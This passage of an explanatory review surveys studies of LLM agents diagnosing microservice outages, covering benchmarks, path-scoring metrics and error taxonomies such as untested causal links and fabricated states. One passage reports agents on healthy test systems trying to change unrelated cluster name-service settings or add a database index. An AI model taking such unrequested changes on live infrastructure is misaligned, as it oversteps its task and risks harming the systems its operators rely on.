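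This is useful evidence that telling a model not to misread data doesn't stop it from doing so, but weaker evidence about the prompt's effect on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 had solved 4.4% of the bank cases in the main experiment, which would be about three of the 70, so even doubling its accuracy would have added only about three correct answers. It also had code errors in 65.5% of its runs, and a better prompt for interpreting results can't help much when the results are wrong.

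The second trial changed the messages between the agent's controller and its executor, which normally receive only summaries from each other. In up to a quarter of steps, depending on the model, the executor wrote code that did something other than what the controller called for, and the controller had no way to detect this. Kim and colleagues had the executor send back its code and full output, including error messages, and had the controller send its full analysis. Communication errors fell in all four models they tested, by about 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22% fewer steps and about 22% less time.

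The paper reports that diagnosis also improved, but the counts are tiny. Fully correct answers rose from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 for Solar Pro 2. The reported percentages imply 41 cases per model, so the three models together gave 3 correct answers out of 123 before the change and 8 after it. If the change made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

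Gemini 2.5 Pro's starting score is also unexpectedly low. It solved 19.9% of the bank cases in the main experiment, so it should have solved about eight of a random 41, but it solved only one. Either these 41 cases are unusually hard or the agent's results vary a great deal from run to run. With both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the improved agent still scored lower than the unimproved agent had on the full set of bank cases. The fuller messages very likely helped the two halves of the agent work together better, but it remains unclear whether they led to more correct diagnoses.

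### Is the architecture to blame?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the main errors come from the agent's architecture and not from the limits of any one model. They argue that the five models differ in maker, price and ability, yet all misread data in at least two thirds of runs, and what the models have in common is the architecture. (The workshop version by Kim and colleagues says "agent framework" instead, meaning everything around the language model, but makes the same argument.)

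The inference doesn't hold, because all five models ran in a single architecture. They are also all language models trained in broadly similar ways, they faced the same 335 cases, and the same judge labelled their runs. Any of these shared factors could produce similar rates. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest a trait of the models as the cause when they discuss the failed prompts, calling the misreadings "a structural property of the generation process".

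Separating the two explanations requires testing several models in several architectures. Later OpenRCA results provide part of this comparison, but only for accuracy, not for misreadings. Gopal and Krishnan ran the same OpenRCA agent with GPT-5.2, and their results for the separate parts of the benchmark add up to 74 fully correct answers out of 335, or 22%. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (August 2026) reports 31.8% for this agent with GPT-5.5 and 36.8% with GLM-5.2, but it measures top-1 accuracy, which may not be the same as the share of fully correct answers. Newer models in an old architecture thus scored two or three times as high as the best model in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

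Changing the architecture can help at least as much. Gopal and Krishnan report that the developers of the RCAFlow system tested it and the OpenRCA agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V3. Across the three parts of the benchmark, the published percentages work out at about 6% for the OpenRCA agent and 39% for RCAFlow. Most of that gain depended on a store of troubleshooting knowledge. Without it, RCAFlow fell to about 12%.

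The most direct test comes from Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, published in October. They ran the OpenRCA agent and several simpler set-ups with the same three models from 2026, on 90 cases from eight datasets. One of the simpler set-ups gave the model a prepared package of evidence and asked for an answer in a single call. Another let the model query the raw telemetry in SQL, a database language, for as long as it liked, up to 100 calls. The figures are the share of cases in which the first answer named a true root cause:

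| Set-up | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA agent | 32.2% | 34.4% | 63.3% |
| Single call | 60.4% | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| SQL agent | 68.5% | 71.1% | 78.9% |

Accuracy depended on both the architecture and the model. With GPT-6 Luna, replacing the OpenRCA agent with the SQL agent more than doubled accuracy. Keeping the OpenRCA agent and replacing GPT-6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly doubled it. Architecture mattered less with the strongest of the three models. Repeated runs of the same set-up with GPT-6 Luna differed by as much as 14 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise, but the larger ones far exceed 14 points.

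Bi and colleagues suspect that agents like OpenRCA's do badly because the program around the model decides too much of what the model reads. OpenRCA's controller, for example, sees only the executor's summaries, never the data. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that these restrictions are the cause, because they didn't remove them from one agent and measure the difference. Only 14 of their 90 cases come from OpenRCA, and they scored the component the agent named, not its reasoning. Kim and colleagues are right that the architecture lowers accuracy, but wrong to disregard the model. Whether the architecture also causes the misreadings is still unknown.

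Riddell and colleagues' models gained little or nothing in accuracy from working in steps, and the smallest often did worse. On Online Boutique, for example, Llama 3.2 included the right component among its three answers for 10% of faults in Straight-Shot and 3% in Plan-and-Execute. The newer models in the table all did better with the SQL agent than with a single call, by 3 to 11 points. The comparison is loose because the two experiments gave the models different tools, but weak multi-step work looks like a limitation of the models of 2024 and early 2025.

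### Cases the telemetry may not settle

Some of the errors on OpenRCA may come from flaws in the benchmark. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes three bank cases and argues that nobody could reliably recover the official answers from the data. In one, the answer is high memory use on a database called Mysql02, but the database's memory use was about 98% before, during and after the fault. In another, 13 components show anomalies, and the official root cause has fewer than many of the others and doesn't appear in the traces. In the third, two components behave almost identically, and the official root cause became faster during the incident.

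Traversal sells a competing approach to diagnosis, so it has an interest in the benchmark looking bad, and three cases out of 335 don't show how common the problem is. But the examples are specific enough to check, and they match the unidentifiable questions described earlier. A model that must name a cause in such a case can only guess, and a judge may count its explanation as a hallucination even though careful reading could not have revealed the answer.

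Other evidence is mixed. Gopal and Krishnan nearly always found anomalies in the faulty component, but their audit covers part of the online market, not the bank. They also found that 41 of the 69 gaps between successive faults were shorter than the half-hour window, so many windows contain signs of a neighbouring fault. An answer that describes the neighbouring fault is based on real evidence but counts as wrong. Bi and colleagues rejected 56 of the 542 cases they screened from their eight datasets because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault.

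OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, includes labels for the causal process as well as the final answer. Junjielong Xu and Pinjia He worked on both.

### Agents on a running system

Both large studies used recorded telemetry, and every case contained a fault. *Between Promise and Pain* (Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, tested agents on live test applications, some of which had no fault. It compared four set-ups built on GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models from 2024. Two used a single agent, and two used a team of a reasoner, an executor and a critic assigned to object to errors. The accuracy figures come from only four problems, each run five times, so the study's examples are more useful than its percentages.

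Besides inventing facts, the agents called nonexistent functions such as "plot_metric" and sometimes repeated the call after seeing it fail. Invalid calls were 4.6% of all tool calls in successful runs and 23.2% in failed ones. The teams invented tools more often than the single agents did, despite the critic.

Cornacchia and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 112 questions about how a hotel-booking application works, after a search program had fetched relevant material. The model correctly answered every question about which services depend on which, whether it had the source code or only written descriptions. It scored 88% with the code and 19% with the descriptions on questions about the route a request takes. For questions about how delays spread, the scores were 88% and 63%. A model from 2024 could thus report dependencies accurately when given the right text, but it was less accurate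 at working out what followed from them.

The agents showed some of their worst behaviour on the healthy systems. In one scenario, a database started slightly later than the service that uses it. The service logged several failed connections, retried, and then connected normally, as the last line of its log showed. The agents kept treating the old errors as a current failure. They repeatedly tested connectivity and processed about five times as much text per step as in runs with a real fault. Some tried to change the settings of the cluster's name service, which was unrelated, or to add an index to the database. An agent concluded that the system was healthy only once.

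## Benchmarks that check how the fault spread, not only where it began

Most benchmarks give full marks to an agent that correctly blames stock-db for the shop's outage, whether it traced the delay through inventory or invented a link through payment. A judge who reads the reasoning can notice the difference, but has to decide each time what counts as support. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks whose answer keys also record how the fault spread or what evidence a sound diagnosis needs.

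### When the loudest service is the right answer

For a long time, benchmarks were so easy that a method could score well without tracing how a fault spread. Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, which counts the alerts on each service and picks the one with the most as the cause. It matched or beat the best specialised methods on most of the public datasets they tried. On one set of Train Ticket faults, it ranked the right service first 80% of the time, against 67% for a published method called BARO. It lost on another set, by 81% to 99%.

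They say this is because the root-cause service also has the most prominent symptoms in most of these cases. The systems are also shallow, and in seven of the datasets no request goes more than two or three calls deep. A model can do well on such data without being able to trace how faults spread.

Their own benchmark, RCABench, contains the 1,430 faults in the ticket system that had a visible effect on users. They started with 31 types of fault and kept the 25 that consistently caused such effects. Eleven existing diagnostic methods, none of them a language model, ranked the right service first in only 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. RCABench gives the root cause at several levels, from the service down to the code, but doesn't give the path the fault took from service to service to reach the symptom.

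### Reasoning forward from a known fault

Researchers can trace how a fault spread because they cause it themselves. A researcher who stalls stock-db's disk at 20:00 already knows the cause and only has to find out how far its effects reached, while an engineer in a real incident has to reason backwards from slow pages.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a labelling procedure called PAVE, based on "forward verification". In rough outline, PAVE would start at the shop's stock-db, where the fault is certain. It would list the services that a stalled database could affect directly, here only inventory, and check whether inventory slowed down after 20:00. Inventory did, so the link from stock-db to inventory would go into the answer key. Repeating the check from inventory would add checkout, and repeating it from checkout would add frontend. The procedure would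 never consider payment's processor spike, because no step leads from stock-db to payment.

*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a snapshot of the data from May, has 500 cases: 314 from Train Ticket, 132 from a hotel-booking application and 54 from OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. In half the cases, the fault's longest route passes through three services or fewer. In at least a quarter, it passes through just two, so there is only one link to get right. The longest route in the data passes through nine services.

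The description of *ops-lite*, a dataset of the same size from the same three systems, gives more detail about the labelling. A program makes the labels by working outward from the injected fault, layer by layer, using a description of that fault registered in advance. If the program's rules miss a way that a fault can spread, a model that correctly reports it would lose marks.

Both datasets also leave out any case whose graph contains a loop, such as when a slow inventory service makes checkout retry and the retries slow inventory further. This simplifies scoring, but it probably removes some of the hardest incidents.

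### The right service without a route

OpenRCA 2.0 tested 11 models in the same agent. On average, they named at least one true root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% of cases they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path. Fang and colleagues call a diagnosis ungrounded when it names a true root-cause service but lacks such a path.

Both figures seem to be shares of all cases, though Lu and colleagues mistakenly quote the first as a share of agents. If each model attempted all 500 cases, it named a true cause in about 380 on average and grounded it in about 308, leaving about 72 correct answers, nearly one in five, without a verified path. If the 61.5% were a share of the 380, that number would double to about 146. An ungrounded diagnosis could contain an invented link, a real link that the fault didn't spread through, or a gap, and the averages don't distinguish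 between these.

The models recovered the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. Some cases have two faults at once, such as one in the hotel application with faults in both its "geo" and "profile" services. In another 55.3% of cases, the agents named a true cause but either missed another or also blamed a service that was not at fault. The 76.0% figure is generous because an agent that blames both stock-db and payment would count towards it.

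Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) also penalises extra suspects. An answer scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the named components that were at fault, so "stock-db and payment" would get 0.5 if only one of them was at fault. On 59 incidents in May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 47%.

However, an extra suspect can be a real cause. Some models named the software that the researchers had used to inject the fault, which did cause the outage but is one step earlier in the causal chain than the root cause in the answer key.

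### Scoring services and links

A path either passes verification or doesn't. Lu and colleagues use two graded scores, which compare the model's graph with the answer key. Let V be the services in the model's graph and V* those in the key, and let E and E* be the links in each. Then

Node F1 = 2 × |V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)

Edge F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

The vertical bars give the number of members in a set, and ∩ means the members that two sets share. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when the answer includes something false or omits something true. A link counts as correct only if it points in the right direction.

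The fault in the shop spread from stock-db to inventory to checkout to frontend, a path of four services and three links. Suppose a model answers stock-db, payment, checkout, frontend. Three of its four services are right, so its Node F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Only the link from checkout to frontend is right, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. A benchmark that checks only the root cause would give this answer full marks.

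The link from stock-db to payment is a hallucinated dependency, and the link from payment to checkout is a spurious causal explanation. Edge F1 penalises both because the answer key records what happened in this incident, not just which components are connected.

| The model's answer | Node F1 | Edge F1 | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock-db → inventory → checkout → frontend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
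| stock-db → payment → checkout → frontend | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2 |
| stock-db → checkout → frontend | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1 |
| stock-db → inventory | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| frontend → checkout → inventory → stock-db | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 |

The last answer lists all the right services but reverses every arrow. The one above it contains no false claims, but it stops halfway and scores only 0.50. A low Edge F1 therefore can't be converted into a rate of invented dependencies without knowing how much of the loss comes from omissions.

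### The same 500 faults in ten set-ups

In August 2026, Lu and colleagues published the largest study to use these scores. They drew 500 cases at random from RCABench and added the missing routes, using the record of each injected fault, the telemetry before and after it, and the system's call graph. A link in a route could be a call or a shared machine.

Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each finished graph, and their decisions matched 97.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.59, because both accepted nearly everything and would often have agreed by chance. Accepting a finished graph is also easier than drawing the same one independently, so the answer key probably contains some debatable links.

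The study covers nine frameworks, the programs that surround the model, and all nine ran with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. One of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten set-ups on 500 cases gave 5,000 trajectories. These are seven of the ten:

| Framework and model | Right root cause | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right | Edge F1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
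| OpsAgent, Qwen | 45.8% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| OpenRCA agent, Qwen | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Even when models identified the right root cause, no set-up averaged an Edge F1 above 0.67. On a route with three links, a model gets that score if it has two links right and one wrong. The models were much better at finding the affected services than at connecting them. The gap was wider in wrong answers, where Node F1 was 16 to 43% lower than in correct answers and Edge F1 was 43 to 69% lower.

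Sonnet found the root cause in 54 more cases than Qwen did in the same framework, but the fault paths in its correct answers scored practically the same as those in Qwen's. Lu and colleagues conclude that the better model raises accuracy without raising the limit on how well paths are reconstructed. The scores may slightly understate how well Sonnet reconstructs paths, because its correct answers must include cases that Qwen got wrong. If those cases were harder, they would have lowered Sonnet's average. A fair comparison would use only the cases that both models solved.

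Sonnet did have a clear advantage on long routes. When the shortest route to the symptom had length 2, ThinkDepth.ai found 85.5% of the root causes with Qwen and 88.2% with Sonnet. At length 4, it found 66.0% with Qwen and 96.8% with Sonnet, and at length 5, it found 57.1% and 85.7%. The percentages imply 94 cases at length 4 but only 21 at length 5, where Qwen's 12 correct answers compare with Sonnet's 18.

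The trajectories suggest why. In 54.3% of steps, Sonnet's next query followed up at least part of what the previous one had found on the fault's route, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Sonnet also checked a particular service or machine's resources, such as memory, in 82.8% of runs. Qwen did so in 16.6%, and spent much of its time searching logs and following traces instead. Longer investigations didn't help in themselves, since failed runs were longer on average than successful ones in every framework that works in steps.

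### What went wrong in 154 failed runs

Lu and colleagues then examined every ThinkDepth.ai run that named the wrong root cause, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They sorted the errors into three families. In the first, the agent never gathered the decisive evidence. In the second, it had the evidence but misread it. In the third, it reached its conclusion by reasoning that no particular piece of evidence supported. This table gives seven of the 12 errors on their list, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

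| Error | Family | Sonnet (50 failed runs) | Qwen (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed link never tested | Not gathered | 27 (54%) | 71 (68%) |
| No check of a named resource | Not gathered | 17 (34%) | 66 (64%) |
| Caller and callee confused | Misread | 43 (86%) | 64 (62%) |
| Loudest service blamed | Misread | 21 (42%) | 34 (33%) |
| Silence taken for health | Misread | 15 (30%) | 46 (44%) |
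| Fabricated state | Unsupported reasoning | 41 (82%) | 21 (20%) |
| First hypothesis kept despite contrary evidence | Unsupported reasoning | 14 (28%) | 36 (35%) |

The most direct way for an agent to reach a false explanation is to assert a causal link it hasn't tested. In the shop, the agent would write "payment slowed checkout" without opening the spans for that call. The claim could still be true, but the agent would have been right by luck.

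An agent can confuse caller and callee even when no data is missing. Checkout's record of its call to inventory shows 1,905 ms, which is how long checkout waited. But an agent may read it as checkout's own slowness and conclude that checkout is delaying inventory. A dependency graph offers little protection against this error because both services and the call between them are real, and only the direction of the fault is wrong.

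The agents had to describe what was wrong with a service by choosing from a prescribed set of states. The third error, a fabricated state, is a state from outside that set, which nobody can check against the telemetry. If the set included "disk stalled", for instance, an agent might instead report that stock-db had a "poisoned connection pool". A fabricated state does not always involve a false dependency. The agent can assign it to the right service, at the right end of a real link, and part of the problem may be that the model ignored the permitted answers.

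Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen but fabricated a state in about 41 of 500 runs (8%), against Qwen's 21 (4%). Lu and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet being better at generating new hypotheses, which it sometimes uses to fill gaps.

These are minimum figures for the 500 runs, because the researchers coded only the failures this way. A run that named the right service for an invented reason would not appear in the table. The two annotators gave identical sets of labels to 144 of the 154 runs, but close agreement was to be expected because they had developed the list of labels together on failed runs from the same framework.

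A later test measured most of these errors in successful runs too. It used six frameworks and two models on 57 incidents from RCA-100, a set of deliberate faults in OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. Of the 684 ordinary runs, about 392 (57.3%) contained an untested link, but only about 81 (11.8%) confused caller and callee. Correct runs averaged 0.7 kinds of error and incorrect runs 3.3. Untested links therefore seem to be common across these agents, while the very high rate of confused directions in the earlier test may be related to Train Ticket or ThinkDepth.ai. The later test excluded fabricated states because the frameworks restrict answers in different ways.

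### Correct answers with evidence missing

Edge F1 scores the graph a model produces, which may not reflect the evidence it checked. A model could draw the shop's route correctly without checking any calls, because online shops usually work that way. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) gives this as a reason to label the evidence as well, since a root-cause label alone can't separate grounded reasoning from "keyword luck". One of its datasets, which has 400 faults, scores agents on the key evidence they cover in each kind of telemetry.

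In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further and ignore what the agent writes about its reasoning. They inject a fault into a running system, confirm that it took effect, and save the responses the diagnostic tools would give at that point. Every agent then investigates the same frozen incident, choosing its own queries. The benchmark has 754 such cases, covering 57 types of fault in the applications and in Kubernetes, the software that runs them.

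For each case, the answer key includes a graph of milestones, which are the facts an investigation must establish to justify its conclusion. In one incident, users report failed payments because a database has become read-only. The agent has to look up what the payment service depends on, identify the order service, and read that service's logs, which show failed writes to the database. The order of independent steps doesn't matter, and different evidence for the same fact earns the same credit.

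GPT-5 gave the correct component and fault type with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on Train Ticket. The best of the 11 models was fully correct in 78% and 68% of cases on the two systems, and GPT-5 can't have done better. So at least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on each system lacked some of the evidence needed to justify them.

That figure is much higher than the one in five from OpenRCA 2.0, but the two benchmarks measure different things. OpenRCA 2.0 requires a true route in the answer. Cloud-OpsBench requires the agent to have made the checks, and an agent can skip a check without saying anything false. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and the figure may well be lower for its successors.

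### Stronger models or better frameworks?

People who build these agents disagree about whether stronger models will prevent false diagnoses or whether the program around the model needs fixing. Kim and colleagues blamed that program's architecture but tested only one. The newer studies vary the model and the architecture separately, and their results give each side some support.

Lu and colleagues' table is evidence that the choice of framework matters. With the same Qwen model, accuracy ranged from 42.6% in mABC to 79.6% in Claude Code, and Edge F1 in correct answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The top three frameworks were general-purpose ones that let the model investigate freely, and all five frameworks designed for root cause analysis did worse. *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, which combined four models with six frameworks, also found that a general-purpose agent beat specialised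 ones.

Bi and colleagues followed one incident to see how a framework can keep a model from finding the fault. In a demonstration shop, the cart service could no longer connect to inventory. Inventory reported no errors, but its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, while cart's log recorded 609 refused connections. GPT-6 Luna found the fault easily when it could write its own queries, and also found it when given the log lines in a single prepared package. Inside Flow-of-Action, a published agent that follows written troubleshooting procedures, the same model identified cart as the cause, because the procedure chosen for the case had no step for reading logs. Inside mABC, its diagnosis also went no further than cart. mABC follows the chain of calls and examines the ones each service receives, so it can't detect a service that has stopped receiving them.

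This is only one incident, and Flow-of-Action normally gets a hint about the type of fault, which Bi and colleagues withheld because it would give away part of the answer. On all 12 incidents from the same source, Flow-of-Action did better than any of the simpler set-ups. But the example shows how a good model can reach a false conclusion because it left out one query.

The same study by Lu and colleagues also has evidence for the other side. Accuracy differed by only two points among the three best frameworks, whereas replacing Qwen with Sonnet added 10.8 points. Artificial Analysis and IBM kept the framework fixed and saw scores from 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 47% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini took an average of 83 steps per incident, yet GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31.

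Better tools also require a model that can use them. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen models various sets of tools and 375 faults to diagnose from metrics. Three of the models made better diagnoses when tools that return a ready-made list of suspects were added to simpler ones. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rarely called the added tools and did worse. The strongest, Qwen3.7-Plus, ranked the right service first in 82.8% of cases with only the ready-made diagnoses and in 85.4% when it wrote all its own analysis code. In some runs, an agent received the correct diagnosis from a tool but abandoned it after consulting more evidence.

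Most of this evidence concerns accuracy. There is much less evidence on false explanations, but it suggests that the framework matters more than the model. Changing the framework greatly affected Edge F1 in correct answers, while changing the model had little effect. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several frameworks and got similar accuracy but very different rates of complete evidence, so a framework can evidently make an agent check more without making it right more often.

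Lu and colleagues offer another reason to think the framework influences which errors occur. On RCA-100, they compared the errors each framework produced with two different models. Error profiles from the same framework had an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for different frameworks. But the comparison left out Sonnet and fabricated states, the model and the error for which the choice of model had mattered most, so it provides little evidence about whether a stronger model introduces new errors.

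### The models of late 2026

Bi and colleagues' October study has the most recent results. Besides the cheaper models described earlier, they tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 90 cases. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the model writes and runs whatever analysis code it likes. The figures are again the share of cases in which the first answer named a true root cause:

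| Model | Single call | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not tested | 86.7% |

The stronger models did better in every set-up, and letting them investigate improved their results further. Giving a model more time to reason raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points with the two investigating agents, and took up to four times as long.

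Much of Sol's improvement over Luna was in consistency. Bi and colleagues ran each model three times with the SQL agent and three times with Codex. Luna got 32 to 36% of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7 to 8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol. So Luna could diagnose most of the cases Sol could, but not reliably, which matters because an on-call engineer usually sees only one run.

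Codex with Sol cost about 15 cents and took less than two minutes per case, so most companies could get the better accuracy. Bi and colleagues scored only the component that an agent named, so their results don't show whether the explanations improved as much. An answer that traced the fault from stock-db through payment would have passed.

One of their results suggests that tracing the fault is still a problem. In 11 of the 90 cases, the fault began in a machine rather than a service. The agents mentioned the right machine in 85 to 90% of their runs on these cases, but mostly named a program running on it as the cause.

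## Evidence from real incidents and deployed tools

In most of the benchmarks, researchers caused the faults and so knew the causes in advance. Evidence about unplanned outages comes from researchers who give models written reports of past incidents, and from engineers who describe how models performed while their own services were failing.

### Microsoft's incident reports

Microsoft researchers began testing models on incident reports in 2023. They first trained versions of GPT-3 on the company's past incidents, so that the models could suggest a new incident's cause from its title and summary. A later Microsoft method skipped this training and put similar past incidents, with their causes, into GPT-4's prompt.

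Neither method told the model which services the failing one depended on. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (Goel, Husain and colleagues, 2024) added that information for 353 incidents from the service behind Microsoft Teams, about half of which began in another service. GPT-4 received each incident's title, a summary from when it opened, and in some versions five similar past incidents. The researchers then added a list of the failing service's dependencies, with a description of each, from Microsoft's dependency-tracking system.

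One task was to say whether a dependency had caused the incident. The list raised GPT-4's F1 score on this task from 0.40 to 0.58. (As with the graph scores, both misses and false alarms lower F1.) This is still poor, because a program that always answered "yes" would score about 0.67, given that about half of the incidents were dependency failures and assuming the usual F1 for "yes" answers.

The list improved the explanations even less. Three of the researchers rated the suggested causes of 30 incidents from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully right). When the prompt included past incidents, adding the list raised the average from 2.67 to 2.77, a difference far too small to be reliable with 30 incidents. When the prompt didn't include them, the list raised the average from 2.27 to 2.63.

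A list of dependencies shows only what could have failed. In one of the incidents, a network outage in Microsoft's Azure cloud delayed the Teams login service's connections to a data store. The opening summary contained no error codes or log details and mentioned no outside service, so even with a perfect list, GPT-4 would have had no evidence for choosing one dependency over another.

### 950 public reports

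Microsoft keeps those reports private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. In October, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) released a public collection of 950 reports that engineers had written about real incidents. The reports come from Atlassian (429), Google Cloud (176), GitHub (144), Microsoft Azure (120) and Google Workspace (81). The collection includes 911 root causes and 832 repairs.

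Two researchers read each report, separated the description of the incident from its cause and repair, and deleted sentences that revealed the answer. They resolved disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was high for the Google and Azure reports (kappa of about 0.9) but only about 0.63 for the GitHub and Atlassian reports, which make up 60% of the collection. The answer key also depends on what each company chose to publish about its own failure.

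The models had much less information than an on-call engineer. They received the title and a short summary that GPT-4.1 had made from the report's description of the incident and its effect on customers. They had no telemetry or dependency graph and couldn't run queries. One report describes delayed and rejected email in Gmail on April 27, 2022. According to the answer key, a configuration change had affected how Gmail manages traffic. A failed machine or a surge of mail would fit the same symptoms, so a model could only guess at the official answer.

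Tran and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-5.2 down to open-weight models with 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's top answer with the engineers' own account using four automatic measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares | Lowest and highest root-cause scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Shared phrases of up to four words | 0 to 3.1 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words found in both texts in the same order | 8.2 to 16.5 |
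| METEOR | Shared words, including synonyms and other forms of a word | 8.3 to 22.9 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, as estimated by a small language model | 77.5 to 82.0 |

(All scores are out of 100. The ranges cover all eight models on all five systems.)

The BERTScores look respectable, but the best is less than five points above the worst. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-4.1 on all five systems, which may reflect its wording as much as the quality of its diagnoses. Adding five similar past incidents to GPT-4.1's prompt raised its BERTScore by about a point or less on the three systems with reported results.

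### A wrong cause that scored well

One case shows how poorly these measures test whether a diagnosis names the right cause. On July 18, 2022, Google's business customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers. The model's diagnosis was a failure in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This diagnosis was wrong, and vague enough to fit almost any upload failure, but it scored highly.

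Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the fault. The model can copy A from the summary and get credit for every word of A, even if it names the wrong fault.

ROUGE-L, which scores a text by the words it shares in order with a reference, can rate a false explanation above a correct one. Suppose a shop's engineers write, "Checkout was slow because a database disk stalled," and a model writes, "Checkout was slow because a payment job stalled." Each sentence has eight words, and they share six in the same order, so the false explanation scores 75 out of 100. A correct explanation in different words, "Purchases hung while stock-db waited for its storage," scores 0.

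BLEU scores, which measure text similarity, also diverged from human ratings in Goel and colleagues' results. When the prompt already included past incidents, adding the dependency list raised the BLEU score by more than a third, from 6.9 to 9.4, but raised the human rating by only about 4%. Without past incidents, the list slightly lowered the BLEU score but raised the human rating. Text similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that these systems' diagnoses are right.

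### What people found when they read the answers

Tran and colleagues also read 375 of the diagnoses, covering 25 incidents for each combination of the five systems and three of the models. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Verdict | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 32 | 33 | 99 |
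| Wrong, with false facts | 36 | 22 | 26 | 84 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 20 | 31 | 22 | 73 |
| Did not name a cause | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong in some other way | 28 | 37 | 38 | 103 |

Only 99 of the 375 diagnoses (26%) were correct, and the three models did about equally well. Of the correct ones, seven matched the engineers' account precisely and 90 left out details. The remaining two named the right cause but added false facts.

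The paper concludes that hallucination and faulty reasoning dominate the errors. Together they account for 157 of the 276 failures, but the largest single group is the 103 that the researchers couldn't assign to either cause. At least 22% of all diagnoses were wrong and contained invented facts. The paper doesn't report how many of those facts were dependencies.

Tran and colleagues attribute much of the fabrication to sparse reports, which give the models too little evidence and lead them to make up plausible details. This is probably right, since the models declined to name a cause in only 4% of cases, even though many of the summaries can't have contained enough information to identify one. But the study didn't compare short and detailed versions of the same report, so it doesn't measure how much fabrication the missing detail caused.

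The models in this check are also old by late 2026 standards. A stronger model would probably recognise more familiar failures, but it couldn't recover a configuration change that isn't in the summary. For many of these incidents, the best it could do is say more often that the cause is unknown.

The models were no better at suggesting repairs. Of 375 suggestions, 97 (26%) were correct, and 177 of the 278 wrong ones contained false facts. GPT-4.1, however, suggested a correct repair for 49 incidents and a correct cause for only 34. A rollback can end many kinds of outage, so a model may suggest the right repair without identifying the cause.

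### More requests or a lost cache?

An agent on a live system can look for the missing evidence. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk to engineers, Alex Palcuie describes using Claude this way at Anthropic, where he works on keeping the Claude models available to customers. By then he was asking Claude about an incident before looking at his own dashboards, but he said it could not replace the on-call engineer, mainly because it mistakes correlation for causation.

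Palcuie's main example is a failure that happens quite often. When Claude answers a customer, its servers cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. If the servers lose the cache, they must suddenly reprocess many conversations. On his graph of such an incident, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and the two fall together.

The lost cache had caused both the extra load and the errors, but whenever he asked Claude to explain the graph, it answered that request volume had increased and the service needed more servers.

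```
Claude's story:   more requests  -->  errors

What happened:    more requests  <--  lost cache  -->  errors
```

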